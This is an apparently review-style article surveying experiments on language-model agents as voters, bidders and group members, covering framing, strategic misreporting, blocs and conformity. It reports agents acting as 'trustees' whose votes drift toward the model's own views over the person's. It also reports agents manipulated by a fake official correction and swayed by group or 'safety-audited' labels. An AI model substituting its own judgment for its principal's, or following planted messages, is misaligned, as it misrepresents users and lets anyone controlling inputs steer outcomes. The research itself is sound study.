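One proposal removes an agent today, while the other removes an agent only if the stock collapses, and only one that is short of fish at that point. A voter can sensibly prefer the second because it may never hurt anyone. The same difference showed up in the full games, where a removal followed in 28 of 31 cases after agents enacted a law whose preview named a victim, but in only 24 of 66 when the preview named nobody.

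To test whether the missing name mattered, Rehm added a line to the deferred version naming the agent it would remove if the stock fell to 10 tons. Approval dropped to 32.6 per cent. A follow-up experiment also included an immediate removal whose preview read "1 agent" instead of giving a name. This fourth version makes it possible to separate the effect of naming the agent from the effect of delaying the removal.

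| Approval of the removal law | Victim not named | Victim named |
|---|---|---|
| Removal at once | 15.0% | 9.3% |
| Removal deferred | 55.0% | 33.0% |

Approval is 45.7 points higher for an unnamed, deferred removal than for a named, immediate one. The share due to timing depends on which change is made first. Dropping the name first raises approval by 5.7 points, and deferring the removal then adds 40.0. Deferring the removal first raises approval by 23.7 points, and dropping the name then adds 22.0. Timing therefore accounts for at least half of the difference, and perhaps most of it.

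Naming the victim comes closer to framing, because careful voters could already identify that agent from the catches on the ballot. The effect depended heavily on whose name appeared. In the deferred version, naming the voter cut approval from 53.8 to 15.3 per cent, while naming another agent cut it only from 56.1 to 50.6. Many voters had probably not worked out from the catches that they were the ones at risk until they saw their own names.

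The timing comparison also differs in more than timing, because an immediate removal appears as a separate line in the preview, whereas a deferred one appears only in the summary or the code. Showing the same law with and without its preview, with the lake in the same state, would measure the effect of the preview on its own, but none of the versions did this.

Rehm also checked whether voters had simply overlooked the removal clause by replacing the summary with the law's full source code on half of the ballots. With the code, approval of the deferred removal fell from 74.3 to 35.4 per cent, and approval of the named, immediate removal fell from 12.3 to 4.2 per cent. The gap between the two approval rates halved in percentage points, but their ratio grew from about six to eight. However, the code made voters more reluctant in general. Rehm had written a harmless version of each law, which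 protected the agent who was short of fish instead of removing it, and approval of the harmless deferred law also fell, from 80.8 to 45.2 per cent. Approval of the deferred removal was lower than approval of its harmless version by about 7 points with the summary and 10 points with the code.

Voters learned little from the source code that they had missed in the summary. When explaining their vote on the deferred law, 66.7 per cent of voters given the summary mentioned the removal, compared with 80.0 per cent of those given the code. Whether those voters approved the law depended on the model. Every Claude Haiku 4.5 voter who mentioned the removal approved the law anyway. GPT-5.4 Nano voters mentioned it in 95 per cent of their explanations and never approved the law when they did.

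### Notes that tell the voter what to want

In the other controlled experiment, the law always removed one named agent immediately. Rehm varied the level of scarcity, whether the law removed the voter or a peer, whether the model reasoned at length, and the note, if any, at the start of the prompt. The experiment produced 5,760 ballots. The table shows approval for the ballots without a note and for four of the eleven notes.

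| Note | Removing a peer | Removing oneself | Removing oneself, fatal scarcity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 15.0% | 33.8% |
| Duty to the community | 56.2% | 51.2% | 91.2% |
| Self-interest | 62.9% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| Removed agent will not survive | 39.6% | 7.9% | 22.5% |
| Due process | 22.5% | 5.0% | 13.8% |

The notes to which Rehm attributes the swing from 2.5 to 91 per cent are short paragraphs, although Rehm calls them "a single sentence of framing". They are not framing under the strict definition. The community note praises the willingness to pass hard rules that make a member leave when the group's survival requires it, and promises that personal sacrifice will be rewarded. The self-interest note tells the agent to put its own survival first and to be sceptical of proposals that would remove it. Each note comes close to telling the agent how to vote. Rehm acknowledges this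 for the community note and treats its effect as an upper bound on what framing can do.

The due-process note permits removal only after a documented violation, public evidence of it and an earlier warning. The law on the ballot met none of these conditions. Adding the note lowered approval of removing a peer by about 28 points, with a drop in all eight models. Telling voters that the removed agent would not survive lowered approval by only about 10 points.

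The due-process note makes the proposal illegitimate, while the note about survival gives worse consequences to a proposal that is still allowed. Because of this difference, the votes don't show that the agents care more about procedure than about a death. The agents reported an ethical concern on more than 90 per cent of ballots under every note, so their stated concern is a poor predictor of how they will vote.

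Extended reasoning increased the effect of the due-process note on the agents' votes. Under fatal scarcity, reasoning raised approval from 34 to 53 of 70 ballots when there was no note, and lowered it from 30 to 18 when the note was included. The drop alone could be due to chance, but the difference between the two changes is too large for that. After reasoning, the agents gave more weight to the number of survivors when removal was allowed, and apparently more weight to the rule when it wasn't.

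The same responsiveness makes agents easy to deceive. In an exploratory test on Qwen 3.5 Flash, Rehm searched for a message that would change the model's vote. The most effective was a fake official correction claiming that scarcity was fatal, that the agent to be removed had agreed, and that it would receive support afterwards. Approval rose from 3 to 37 of 40 ballots. The new votes would have been reasonable if those claims had been true.

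### Voting as a person would, or for that person's good

An agent that votes on behalf of a person can act as a delegate, voting as the person would, or as a trustee, voting for what it judges to be in the person's interest. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared these roles using GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku. GPT-4o wrote 100 profiles of imaginary American voters. The models voted on policies covering ten contested topics, such as immigration and the minimum wage, and five on which experts largely agree, such as vaccination and water fluoridation.

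For a delegate vote, the model predicted how the person would vote. For a trustee vote, it scored from 0 to 100 how good it would be for the person if the policy passed and if it failed, both in the short term and in the long term. A program then calculated the value of each outcome as

value = α × short-term score + (1 − α) × long-term score,

and voted for the outcome with the higher value. The weight α runs from 0, where only the long term counts, to 1, where only the short term does. (Another version used scores for six five-year periods.)

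One profile described Maria, a Republican who looks after her elderly parents. Claude Sonnet predicted that she would vote no on universal healthcare. When acting as her trustee, it scored the policy passing at 55 in the short term and 70 in the long term, and the policy failing at 75 in the short term and 50 in the long term. The program therefore votes yes for her when α, the weight on the short term, is below one half, and no when it is above. Changing the model's role and the weight given to the future can thus reverse her vote for the same profile and policy.

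On contested topics, trustee votes that favoured the long term moved towards the model's own position. Fulay and colleagues had measured that position by asking each model for its view without a profile. The share of votes matching it rose from 63 to 83 per cent for GPT-4o and from 57 to 72 per cent for Claude Sonnet. The models' own positions leaned liberal, so the change mainly affected conservative voters. Agreement with the model rose from 19 to nearly 62 per cent for Republican profiles and from 54 to 76 per cent for profiles earning under $50,000, but fell slightly for Democrats, from 92 to 86 per cent. In some cases trustee votes moved away from the model's position, as Claude Sonnet's did on the minimum wage.

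On the topics with expert agreement, trustee votes generally moved towards the experts. Support for limiting carbon emissions rose from about 75 per cent to nearly 100. But the models' own positions almost always matched the experts' on these topics, so the experiment can't show whether the trustee used expert knowledge or substituted its own view.

Votes on a contested topic can change with the wording for reasons other than political bias. For example, GPT-4o predicted that a Republican in poor health would oppose a government pension for everyone over 65 because she believed in self-reliance. When acting as her trustee, it scored the pension highly because she needed the money. Both judgements can be correct. The scoring task is mainly about what would benefit her, so it gives little weight to a principle she would uphold at her own expense. The voters were imaginary, so nobody could ask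 them which kind of vote they would have wanted.

### Unsettled preferences or sensible responses?

The swing in self-removal doesn't establish Rehm's conclusion that the agents have almost no stable disposition, because an agent that gets its goals from a prompt should vote differently when the prompt gives it different goals. The agents also responded to whether a sacrifice would help. Without a note, they accepted their own removal on 4 per cent of ballots under abundance, where it would have saved nobody, and on 34 per cent under fatal scarcity. The community note changed almost nothing under abundance.

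The strict tests are better evidence that the models' preferences are unsettled, because they change neither the goal nor the consequences. The gaps of 27 to 79 points that Chandramouli and Gernand found are hard to explain as a sensible response. GPT-4o mini was also inconsistent when it acted as a trustee in Fulay and colleagues' experiment, voting to raise tariffs on most imports in about 97 per cent of cases and to keep tariffs low in practically all of them.

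Most of this evidence comes from models that answered without extended reasoning. Ge and colleagues' results suggest that reasoning models are much more consistent, but those models were choosing between gambles whose expected payoffs they could calculate. Training in mathematics should help most with that kind of question. It is still unclear whether the same models are as consistent on immigration or abortion, where no calculation settles the answer.

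Users can test whether wording sways an agent that votes for them by giving it the same proposal in two equivalent wordings, just as they can test for order effects by reversing the options. This check will miss the effect of a note in the prompt about community duty or self-interest, because the note would push both answers in the same direction. The person the agent represents should therefore control the part of the prompt that sets its goals, and the organiser of the vote should supply only the proposal and its consequences. For a conditional law, the consequences should include who would be affected if the condition were met today. In Rehm's replay, adding a line with this information cut agents' approval of their own deferred removal by 38.6 points.

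## Sincere and strategic voting

A sincere vote reports the voter's true preferences, and a strategic vote misreports them to get an outcome the voter likes better. To tell which kind a ballot is, a researcher has to know the agent's true ranking, everyone else's votes, and what would have happened if the agent had voted differently.

Suppose ten agents choose between A, B and C by plurality, and ties go to C. One agent prefers A to B and B to C. The other nine give A one vote, B four and C four.

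| The tenth agent votes for | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (sincere) | 2 | 4 | 4 | C, on the tie-break |
| B | 1 | 5 | 4 | B |
| C | 1 | 4 | 5 | C |

If the agent votes sincerely for A, its favourite, the winner is C, its last choice. A cannot win whichever way the agent votes, so its best choice is to vote for B, which elects B.

In general, let f be the voting rule, s the voter's sincere ballot and R the ballots of all the other voters, so that f(s, R) is the winner when the voter is sincere. Another ballot q is a profitable misreport if

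the voter truly prefers f(q, R) to f(s, R).

In the example, f(s, R) is C and f(q, R) is B.

Changing the voting rule can remove some of these opportunities but not all of them. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard published in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite published separately in 1975, applies to rules that choose a single winner from voters' rankings, where voters may hold any ranking. If there are at least three options, each option wins under some set of ballots, the rule involves no chance, and no single voter always decides the result, then for at least one set of preferences, some voter can get a result they prefer by misreporting their ranking.

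Dropping any one of these conditions allows a rule that nobody can exploit. With only two options, a simple majority vote is safe. Drawing one ballot at random and electing its first choice is also safe, because the voter whose ballot is drawn gets its first choice. A majority vote between A and B that ignores C is safe too, but then C can never win. Under a dictatorship, nobody gains by lying, because the dictator already gets its first choice and the other ballots don't affect the result.

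The theorem guarantees that opportunities for strategic voting exist, but not that they are common. If the nine other agents had given C six votes, the tenth agent could not have changed the result.

### What counts as a strategic vote

Researchers use "strategic" for several kinds of behaviour, and only some of them involve a misreport that works. Switching from A to B in the example is a successful misreport. If the other nine had given A one vote, B three and C five, an agent that miscounted might still switch to B, but its attempt to vote strategically would fail because C would win by 5 votes to 4.

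An agent that votes for its own proposal is voting sincerely if it wants that proposal to win, even if the vote looks selfish. Bloc voting, where a group of agents support the same option, is sincere if they all like that option best and strategic if some of them misreport their preferences to make it win. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) counts a joint misreport as an improvement if it leaves no member of the group worse off than sincere voting would and at least one member better off. Researchers need every member's true ranking to apply that test, but most simulations of voting agents do not specify these rankings.

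### A benchmark that checks every ballot

Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues designed a benchmark, or standard set of test problems, for misreports of preferences by a single voter. Each problem is an election with five voters and three to five options. The agent receives its true ranking of the options, the other four ballots, the voting rule and the tie-breaking order, and returns a ballot.

A program that the researchers call an oracle then works out the winner for every ballot the agent could have cast. Five options allow 120 rankings, or 32 sets of approved options under approval voting, so the program can try them all. Comparing each winner with the result of a sincere vote shows whether the agent could have gained by misreporting its preferences and which ballots did best. The score depends only on the ballot, so the agent's explanation does not affect it.

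The benchmark has 600 elections, and a profitable misreport exists in half of them. The elections use plurality, Borda count, approval voting, instant runoff and Copeland's method, which gives an option one point for each head-to-head win and half a point for each tie. In the elections with a profitable misreport, the discovery rate is the share in which the agent finds one, and the near-miss rate is the share in which it casts an insincere ballot but gains nothing. The false-manipulation rate is the share of the other elections in which the agent casts an insincere ballot.

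| Way of voting | Discovery | Near miss | False manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always sincere | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random valid ballot | 22.0% | 70.8% | 92.8% |
| Best ballot found by the oracle | 100% | 0% | 0% |

These calibration figures come from simple programs. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues report no results for language models, but they plan to run four model configurations with four prompts each, which would give 9,600 responses. They found no peer-reviewed study that had measured these rates in language models, which their benchmark is designed to do.

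The calibration figures will be needed to interpret the results when they arrive, because random ballots often succeed, and more often under some rules than others. In elections where a voter can gain by misreporting their preferences, a random ballot succeeds 12.8 per cent of the time under the Borda count and 29.9 per cent under instant runoff. A model with a discovery rate of 25 per cent would do about twice as well as chance under Borda but worse than chance under instant runoff. Random ballots also sometimes lead to a worse winner for the voter, so they improve the winner's place in the voter's ranking by only 0.05 places on average, compared with 1.26 for the best ballots.

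Two of the benchmark's definitions could make honest agents look strategic. Agents must submit a full ranking even under plurality, which counts only first choices. With five options, 24 rankings put the same option first, but only one of them counts as sincere. An agent that put its true favourite first and shuffled the rest would be voting honestly, but the benchmark would record a near miss or a false manipulation. Under approval voting, a ballot counts as sincere only if it approves exactly the top half of the options, rounded up. An agent that found only one of five options acceptable and approved only that one would count as misreporting.

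### When misreporting is a mistake

The closest measurements come from auctions and matching procedures, such as those that assign students to schools. Some of their rules are strategy-proof, meaning that no participant can gain by misreporting its preferences. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not rule these out, because it assumes that participants may rank the outcomes in any order, whereas a bidder cares only about whether it wins and what it pays.

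In a second-price auction, each bidder submits one secret bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose an item is worth $30 to a bidder and the best rival bid is $25. Any bid above $25 wins the item for $25, a gain of $5, which the bidder would miss by bidding less than $25. If the best rival bid is $33, the bidder can win only by paying more than the item is worth to them. Bidding the true value is therefore always at least as good as any other bid.

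In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) tested whether four models would find this strategy. They also ran the auction as an ascending clock, where the price rises in steps of 50 cents and each bidder decides at every step whether to stay in. The last bidder left pays the price at which its final rival dropped out. The best strategy is again based on the bidder's true value, which here means staying in until the price reaches it. This is easier to see in the clock auction because, below that price, a bidder that stays in can't lose money and might gain some, while one that leaves gets nothing.

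The matching experiment used deferred acceptance. Students apply to schools in the order they ranked them, and each school provisionally keeps its highest-priority applicant. Rejected students apply to their next choice, where they can displace a student the school was holding. A student's best strategy is to rank the schools honestly. Zhu and colleagues compared asking agents for a full ranking of four schools with asking them, one school at a time, whether it was their favourite among those left.

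| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average bid minus true value, sealed bids | −$0.5 | −$1.6 | −$3.3 | −$5.3 |
| Average bid minus true value, ascending clock | −$0.1 | −$1.2 | −$0.5 | −$0.3 |
| Pairs of schools in the wrong order, full ranking | 6% | 8% | 1% | 3% |
| Wrong answers, one question at a time | 8.2% | 0% | 0% | 1.4% |

The clock brought all four models closer to truthful bidding. It is less clear whether simpler questions helped in matching, because one of the last two rows gives a share of pairs in a ranking and the other a share of separate answers. Claude's 8.2 per cent therefore doesn't show that it became less honest, and the two zeros don't show how much the other models improved.

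The agents' written plans help explain the low bids. The most common plan was to "bid just below my value to keep a profit margin", which makes sense when winners pay their own bid but is a mistake when they pay someone else's. Of the four bidders, Gemma misreported its value the most and understood the auction least, so misreporting is not always a sign of strategy.

Short explanations of the rules also helped. Telling bidders that their bid determines whether they win, not what they pay, cut the average error in either direction from $3.20 to $1.95. Explaining what happens after a winning and a losing bid cut it to $1.29. Both effects were significant as planned comparisons, but narrowly missed the 5 per cent threshold after a correction for all twenty prompts in the study. In matching, telling agents that a rejection only sends them on to their next choice cut the share of pairs they put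 in the wrong order from 4.2 per cent to 0.2 per cent.

Zhu and colleagues chose models that made enough errors for a change of interface to matter. These models are much older than the study, and more capable models were already close to truthful play. As judged by a separate language model, 2.7 per cent of the written plans by the four main models explained why truthful bidding is safe, compared with 45 per cent of those by newer frontier models. Confusion about the rules is therefore probably a smaller source of misreports today.

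### When misreporting can pay

The reassurance about rejections would be false under the Boston mechanism, an older procedure for assigning school places. It also goes through students' choices in order, but each acceptance is final. Suppose there are three schools, X, Y and Z, with one place each, and student 1 ranks them in that order. Student 2 also wants X most and has priority there. Student 3 wants Y most, but Y gives priority to student 1.

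If all three are honest, student 2 takes X and student 3 takes Y in the first round. Student 1 then applies to Y, finds it full and ends up at Z. Student 1 would have got into Y by listing it first. But this misreport is risky. If student 2 had listed Z first, student 1 could have got into X by being honest and would have missed it by listing Y first. Under deferred acceptance, student 1 gets into Y by being honest, because Y drops student 3 when student 1 applies.

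*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) tested both procedures and three others with language-model agents. Five agents applied to five others, in markets described as jobs, high schools or nurseries. All the agents knew the procedure and everyone's preferences, which made it as easy as possible to work out a lie that would benefit them.

One of the procedures was efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance. It identifies students who made a school reject someone else and were later rejected there themselves, removes those applications and runs deferred acceptance again. This gives some students a better place, but it also lets students gain by misreporting for some combinations of preferences. In an earlier experiment that Hoshino and colleagues use for comparison, 65 to 70 per cent of people reported honestly under the adjusted version and 45 to 55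 per cent under ordinary deferred acceptance, even though the adjustment makes it possible to gain by lying.

Hoshino and colleagues expected language-model agents to follow the incentives more closely than people do, and so to be more honest than people under the ordinary version and less honest under the adjusted one. The agents were substantially more honest than people under both. They were also not always more honest under top trading cycles than under the adjusted version, even though top trading cycles, in which students in effect swap their priorities, is strategy-proof and the adjusted version is not.

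This is evidence against the idea that agents look for an advantage whenever the rules allow one. They may not have knowingly passed up a gain, though, because lying in the adjusted version helps only agents with certain preferences, and they may not have worked out which ones. In both matching experiments, honesty depended on more than whether the rule was strategy-proof. In Zhu and colleagues' study, agents that submitted full rankings made errors when honesty was the best strategy, and a one-line explanation eliminated nearly all of those errors.

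### Agents that vote for their own laws

In *NomicLaw* (2025), Hota and Jokinen had agents write and vote on rules for legal problems raised by AI. In each of five rounds, every agent proposed a rule, argued for it and voted for one proposal, which could be its own. An agent got 10 points if its proposal won. If the vote was tied or undecided, agents got 5 points each.

The experiments used ten open models, including Llama 2, Llama 3, Gemma 3 and DeepSeek-R1. Mixed groups had one agent per model, and uniform groups had five copies of the same model. In mixed groups, the share of votes that agents cast for themselves ranged from 3 per cent for Gemma 3 to 44 per cent for Llama 3. In uniform groups, it reached 87 per cent for Llama 2, 74 per cent for Qwen3 and 55 per cent for Gemma 2.

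Hota and Jokinen conclude that mixing models makes agents less likely to choose themselves, but the groups also differed in size. An agent that voted at random would choose itself 10 per cent of the time in a group of ten and 20 per cent in a group of five. The difference in size alone can't explain a rate of 87 per cent, but it makes the effect of mixing hard to measure. Each model also played each legal problem only once in a uniform group, so Hota and Jokinen describe those results without testing their significance.

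Under this scoring, agents can have an honest reason to vote for themselves. If five agents all do so, the round is tied and they collect 25 points in total, whereas a clear winner collects only 10. An agent that wants points and votes for its own proposal is voting sincerely. An insincere vote would more likely be for another agent's proposal. For example, an agent whose own proposal has no chance could vote for the runner-up to force a tie and earn 5 points. The experiment can't identify such votes, because the agents had no assigned ranking of the proposals and may have voted for another agent's rule because they judged it better.

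Reciprocity might show whether agents trade votes. Hota and Jokinen measured how often an agent voted for someone who had voted for it in the previous round, and found a rate of 16 per cent in mixed groups and 45 per cent in uniform ones. Again, random voting would produce a higher rate in the smaller groups: 20 per cent, compared with 10 per cent in the larger ones.

Group size can distort such a comparison, as the density of the voting network shows. Density is the share of all possible links between agents that votes create, and it was 0.11 in mixed groups of ten and 0.25 in uniform groups of five. Ten agents who cast one vote each always produce 10 of 90 possible links, or 0.11, and five agents always produce 5 of 20, or 0.25, whoever they vote for. Hota and Jokinen read the higher figure as denser support within uniform groups, but group size alone explains it. The same calculation implies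 that self-votes count as links. If they also count as returned votes, an agent that keeps voting for itself would raise the reciprocity rate without trading votes with anyone.

### Two workers who elect each other

The voters have more at stake in *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025). They are workers in a simulated economy who decide how many hours to work, and a planner sets their taxes. In the version with elections, the workers choose a new planner by majority vote every tax year, after reading each candidate's statement and proposed tax schedule.

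In a run with three workers, all using Llama 3.1 8B, two repeatedly elected each other. Their utility, the simulation's measure of how well off a worker is, stayed at around 8,000, while the third worker's was about 25 per cent lower. Karten and colleagues describe this as a tyranny of the majority that emerged without any instruction.

The two workers may have voted sincerely or strategically. If they wanted similar taxes, each could sincerely have preferred the other's schedule to the third worker's. But if every worker likes its own schedule best and votes for itself, all three candidates tie, so a worker might strategically support its second choice to keep out its last. Comparing each worker's ballot with its ranking of the three tax schedules would distinguish these explanations. The result also comes from a single run with a small model. When 100 workers voted, the planner changed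 almost every year, so a stable pair of allies is not a general feature of the simulation.

### Blocs that nobody gains from

Agents can also form blocs when they have nothing to gain. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) asked groups of 9, 12 or 25 agents to agree on a leader. In every round, each agent voted, then sent its vote and a short message to two others. The group succeeded if one candidate got at least 75 per cent of the votes within 20 rounds. No agent had a preferred candidate or any reward of its own.

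The agents ran on up to five families of open models, such as Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS. In some runs, the agents saw which family each agent belonged to. Del Giudice and colleagues grouped the agents by who adopted whose votes and scored how closely these groups matched the model families. The score is about 0 if the groups and families are unrelated and 1 if they match perfectly.

| What the agents saw | Match between voting groups and families |
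|---|---|
| No labels | 0.02 to 0.08 |
| True family labels | 0.24 to 0.53 |
| Shuffled family labels | 0.18 to 0.35 (with the labels shown) |

The blocs followed the labels even when the labels were wrong, and they formed even when Del Giudice and colleagues replaced the family names with colours. The agents were therefore not just recognising a similar writing style or relying on a model's reputation. A further test supports this, since a model assigned a higher probability to another agent's vote when the two shared a visible label, whether or not they were really the same model.

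These votes are not strategic in the strict sense, because an agent with no preference between candidates can't misreport one. With nine agents, no bloc could have won by itself, because the winner needed seven votes and no family had more than four members. The labels mainly caused delay. Groups that saw the true labels took about 1.4 times as many rounds and produced about 1.8 times as much text. Their success rate was 4 per cent lower in relative terms with 9 agents and about 15 per cent lower with 12 or 25. An organiser can avoid these effects by not telling agents which model the others run on.

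A researcher who saw only the votes could easily mistake a bloc based on labels for a deliberate alliance. Running the same election without labels would show which it was, since only an alliance based on shared interests should survive.

### Ability, inclination and instructions

None of these experiments measures how well agents can find an insincere ballot that gets them a better result. In a small election, the model's skill may hardly matter, because an agent that can run code could try all 120 possible ballots. But it would not usually know the other voters' ballots. An organiser can keep these secret by collecting all the votes before revealing any, though an agent might still guess them from an earlier discussion.

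A misreport that would help one voter can also fail when many voters run on the same model. Suppose thirteen agents vote by plurality and C loses any tie. Four rank A first and B second, four rank B first and A second, and five rank C first. If everyone votes sincerely, C wins with five votes. Any one of the first eight agents could prevent this by switching to its second choice, which would then tie with C and win. But if all eight are copies that reason in the same way, they all switch. A and B then swap supporters and still have four votes each, so C wins. The benchmark gives only one agent the chance to misreport, so it can't detect this problem.

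The benchmark's four prompts don't directly test whether agents misreport their preferences when nobody suggests it, which is a separate question from whether they can. One prompt tells the agent to vote according to its true preferences, and another reminds it that honest voting is important. The other two ask for the ballot that gets the best possible winner, and one of these also casts the agent as an expert in voting theory. Each prompt therefore pushes the agent towards either honest or strategic voting. To measure the agent's own inclination, researchers would need a fifth prompt that gives only the preferences and the voting rule and asks for a vote. For now, the best available sign is Hoshino and colleagues' matching results, which point towards honesty.

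Comparing the benchmark's prompts would show how much an instruction to be strategic changes the votes, but the result is hard to predict from existing work. When Zhu and colleagues asked bidders to think about what their opponents would do, the average bidding error grew by $0.76. That may not carry over to elections, because a strategic voter has to consider the other votes, while the best bid in a second-price auction doesn't depend on the other bids. The effect may also differ between models, as it did when Za and colleagues told agents to be "rational".

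An agent that votes sincerely on someone's behalf can leave that person worse off. In the election with ten agents, a sincere delegate would give its user the worst of the three outcomes. The user may reasonably want the delegate to vote for B, while the organiser may reasonably want honest ballots, for instance to learn how much support A really has. If neither gives an instruction, the delegate's vote depends on habits the model learned in training.

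## Conformity and herding

Conformity occurs when an agent sees other agents' answers and changes its own towards them. Herding occurs when a group converges on an option because its members copy earlier choices. Both look the same in the final count as agreement that existed from the start, so researchers have to find out what each agent would have answered alone.

### Why an agent might follow the others

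An agent that switches from A to B after six others choose B may have learned something. If the others are usually right, their answers are evidence the agent should consider.

The agent may also have yielded to social pressure, going along with the group even though its own evidence still favoured A. People do this to avoid standing out. A language model has no reputation to protect, but it may reproduce the habit from the human-written text it was trained on.

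Deference to a user, often called sycophancy, means agreeing with the person the agent works for. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, argue that training on human ratings can reward this kind of agreement, while a model gets no reward for pleasing another agent.

A cascade is a group pattern in which each agent copies earlier choices, so later choices add no new information, even if every agent is learning sensibly.

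An experiment could separate these explanations by keeping the question and the displayed answers the same and changing one other thing at a time.

| Explanation | What the researcher changes | What the explanation predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | What the agent knows about the others' accuracy | The agent ignores answers that it knows are random |
| Social pressure | Whether the others will see the agent's answer | The agent conforms less in secret |
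| Deference to a user | Whether the answer comes from the user or from other agents | The agent follows the user more |
| Cascade | Whether agents in many parallel groups see earlier choices or answer in secret | Groups that see earlier choices settle on different options, while secret groups give similar results |

The experiments below each cover only part of this design.

### How sensible agents settle on a wrong answer

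Abhijit Banerjee and, in a separate paper, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published the classic models of cascades in 1992. A simple version shows how a group can make the wrong choice even when every member reasons correctly.

Agents choose one after another between A and B, which are equally likely to be right. Each agent has an independent private signal, such as its own reading of the evidence, that points to the right option 70 per cent of the time. Each agent sees all the earlier choices but not the signals behind them.

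The first agent follows its signal and chooses, say, A. If the second agent's signal also points to A, the agent chooses A. If the signal points to B, the two signals cancel out, and we can assume that the agent follows its own signal. The first two choices therefore reveal the first two signals.

Now suppose that both agents chose A and the third agent's signal points to B. It has evidence of two signals for A and one for B, so the odds in favour of A are

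(0.7/0.3)² × (0.3/0.7) = 0.7/0.3.

A has a 70 per cent chance of being right, so the third agent should choose it. But the third agent would have chosen A whatever its signal was, so the fourth agent learns nothing from that choice. The fourth agent is in the same position as the third, and so is every agent after it.

If the first two agents disagree, their signals cancel out and the next two start afresh. Both signals in a pair are right with probability 0.49, both are wrong with probability 0.09, and they differ with probability 0.42. The first pair that agrees decides the outcome, so the chance that the group settles on the wrong option is

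0.09 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 15.5 per cent.

A cascade starts only when one option leads by two choices, so two matching choices in a row are not always enough. After A, B, B, for example, B leads by only one, and a fourth agent with a signal for A would still choose A. But only 1.3 per cent of groups are still not in a cascade after ten agents. Adding agents beyond ten hardly changes the error rate, whereas adding independent votes keeps reducing it.

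| How the decision is made | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|
| One agent alone | 30% |
| Majority of 5 independent votes | 16.3% |
| Cascade in a large group | 15.5% |
| Majority of 11 independent votes | 7.8% |
| Majority of 101 independent votes | about 0.001% |

A thousand agents in a cascade do only slightly better than five that vote independently, and they do worse if they give too little weight to their own signals. The group would be wrong 24.7 per cent of the time if agents tossed a coin whenever the evidence was balanced, and 30 per cent of the time if they all copied the first agent.

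### Seven peers with the same wrong answer

In the early 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched a fourth in length. The answer was obvious, but seven to nine others secretly working with him had all just named the same wrong line. People went along with them in about 32 per cent of these trials. When one of the others gave the right answer, the rate fell to about 5.5 per cent.

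Soffer and colleagues adapted this experiment in September 2026 for 12 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, ranging in size from 3 to 72 billion parameters. The nine tasks included science questions, logic puzzles and a version of Asch's lines drawn with equals signs. Each model first answered alone. The researchers then repeated the questions it got right, this time below a list in the prompt of seven invented "previous participants" who all gave the same wrong letter. The conformity rate is the share of these questions on which the model switched to that letter.

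The models conformed 13.3 per cent of the time on average. For the six models that had solved at least 70 per cent of the questions when working alone, the average was 10.4 per cent, about a third of the rate Asch reported. Llama 3.2 3B conformed 40.8 per cent of the time, and no other model exceeded 16.9 per cent.

On the line task, five of the 12 models conformed more often than Asch's participants did. All five had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and small models often did poorly on this task even without peers. The comparison with people is also loose, because Asch's participants could see the lines and had to answer aloud in front of the others.

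Each model tended to conform most on the tasks that were hardest for the other models. Guessing may partly explain this. A model that knows the answers to 31 of 100 four-option questions and guesses the rest will get about 48 right, 17 of them by luck. Keeping only the correct answers still includes those lucky guesses, and it is sensible to give up a guess when seven others disagree. In the 14 combinations of model and task where conformity exceeded 32 per cent, the models had typically solved only about half of the questions when answering alone.

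Two other results also fit learning better than social pressure. Asking the models to explain their reasoning before answering halved the average rate, to 6.7 per cent. A single correct peer made a large difference to Asch's participants but almost none to the models, whose average rate was 14.1 per cent with that peer and 13.3 per cent without. An ally helps people partly by showing that dissent is acceptable, but as evidence, six votes to one is not very different from seven to none. The smaller models seem to have been counting votes, since they mostly gave up the wrong answer only as the number of correct peers approached a majority.

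### Peers from one's own group

Soffer and colleagues added group labels and got results that learning can't explain. In one version, they told the model in the prompt that it belonged to Group Blue and that the other participants belonged to Group Blue or Group Green. In the others, the labels distinguished AI systems from humans, or the model's own family from GPT models.

| Label on the wrong majority | Own group | Other group |
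|---|---|---|
| Blue or Green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI or human | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Own model family or GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% |

Without labels, the rate was 13.3 per cent. The increase for the model's own family and the decrease for humans were both small enough to be due to chance. The colour labels had the largest effect, even though colours are irrelevant to who is right. Del Giudice and colleagues found a similar effect when arbitrary labels split their agents into voting blocs.

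A correct peer could even increase conformity to a wrong majority. When the majority came from the model's own group, average conformity rose from 16.7 to 21.4 per cent if a member of the other group gave the right answer. The increase was larger when the prompt described both the model and the wrong majority as safety-aligned or safety-audited. Average conformity then rose from 23.5 to 35.8 per cent if a single peer without that credential gave the right answer. Anyone who controls the labels can therefore change an agent's answer without offering evidence. Step-by-step reasoning removed most of the effects of group membership, but the researchers did not test the safety credentials with it.

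Soffer and colleagues also use these results to distinguish conformity from sycophancy. If the conformity were mainly sycophancy toward people, the models should have followed human majorities most, but they followed AI majorities more. The evidence is indirect because the humans were fellow participants, not the user.

### Peers with a track record

An agent can judge how reliable its peers are after working with them for some time. Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, included repeated interactions with the same peers in BenchForm, a benchmark of 3,299 multiple-choice questions on reasoning and language. They tested 11 models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and several sizes of Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.

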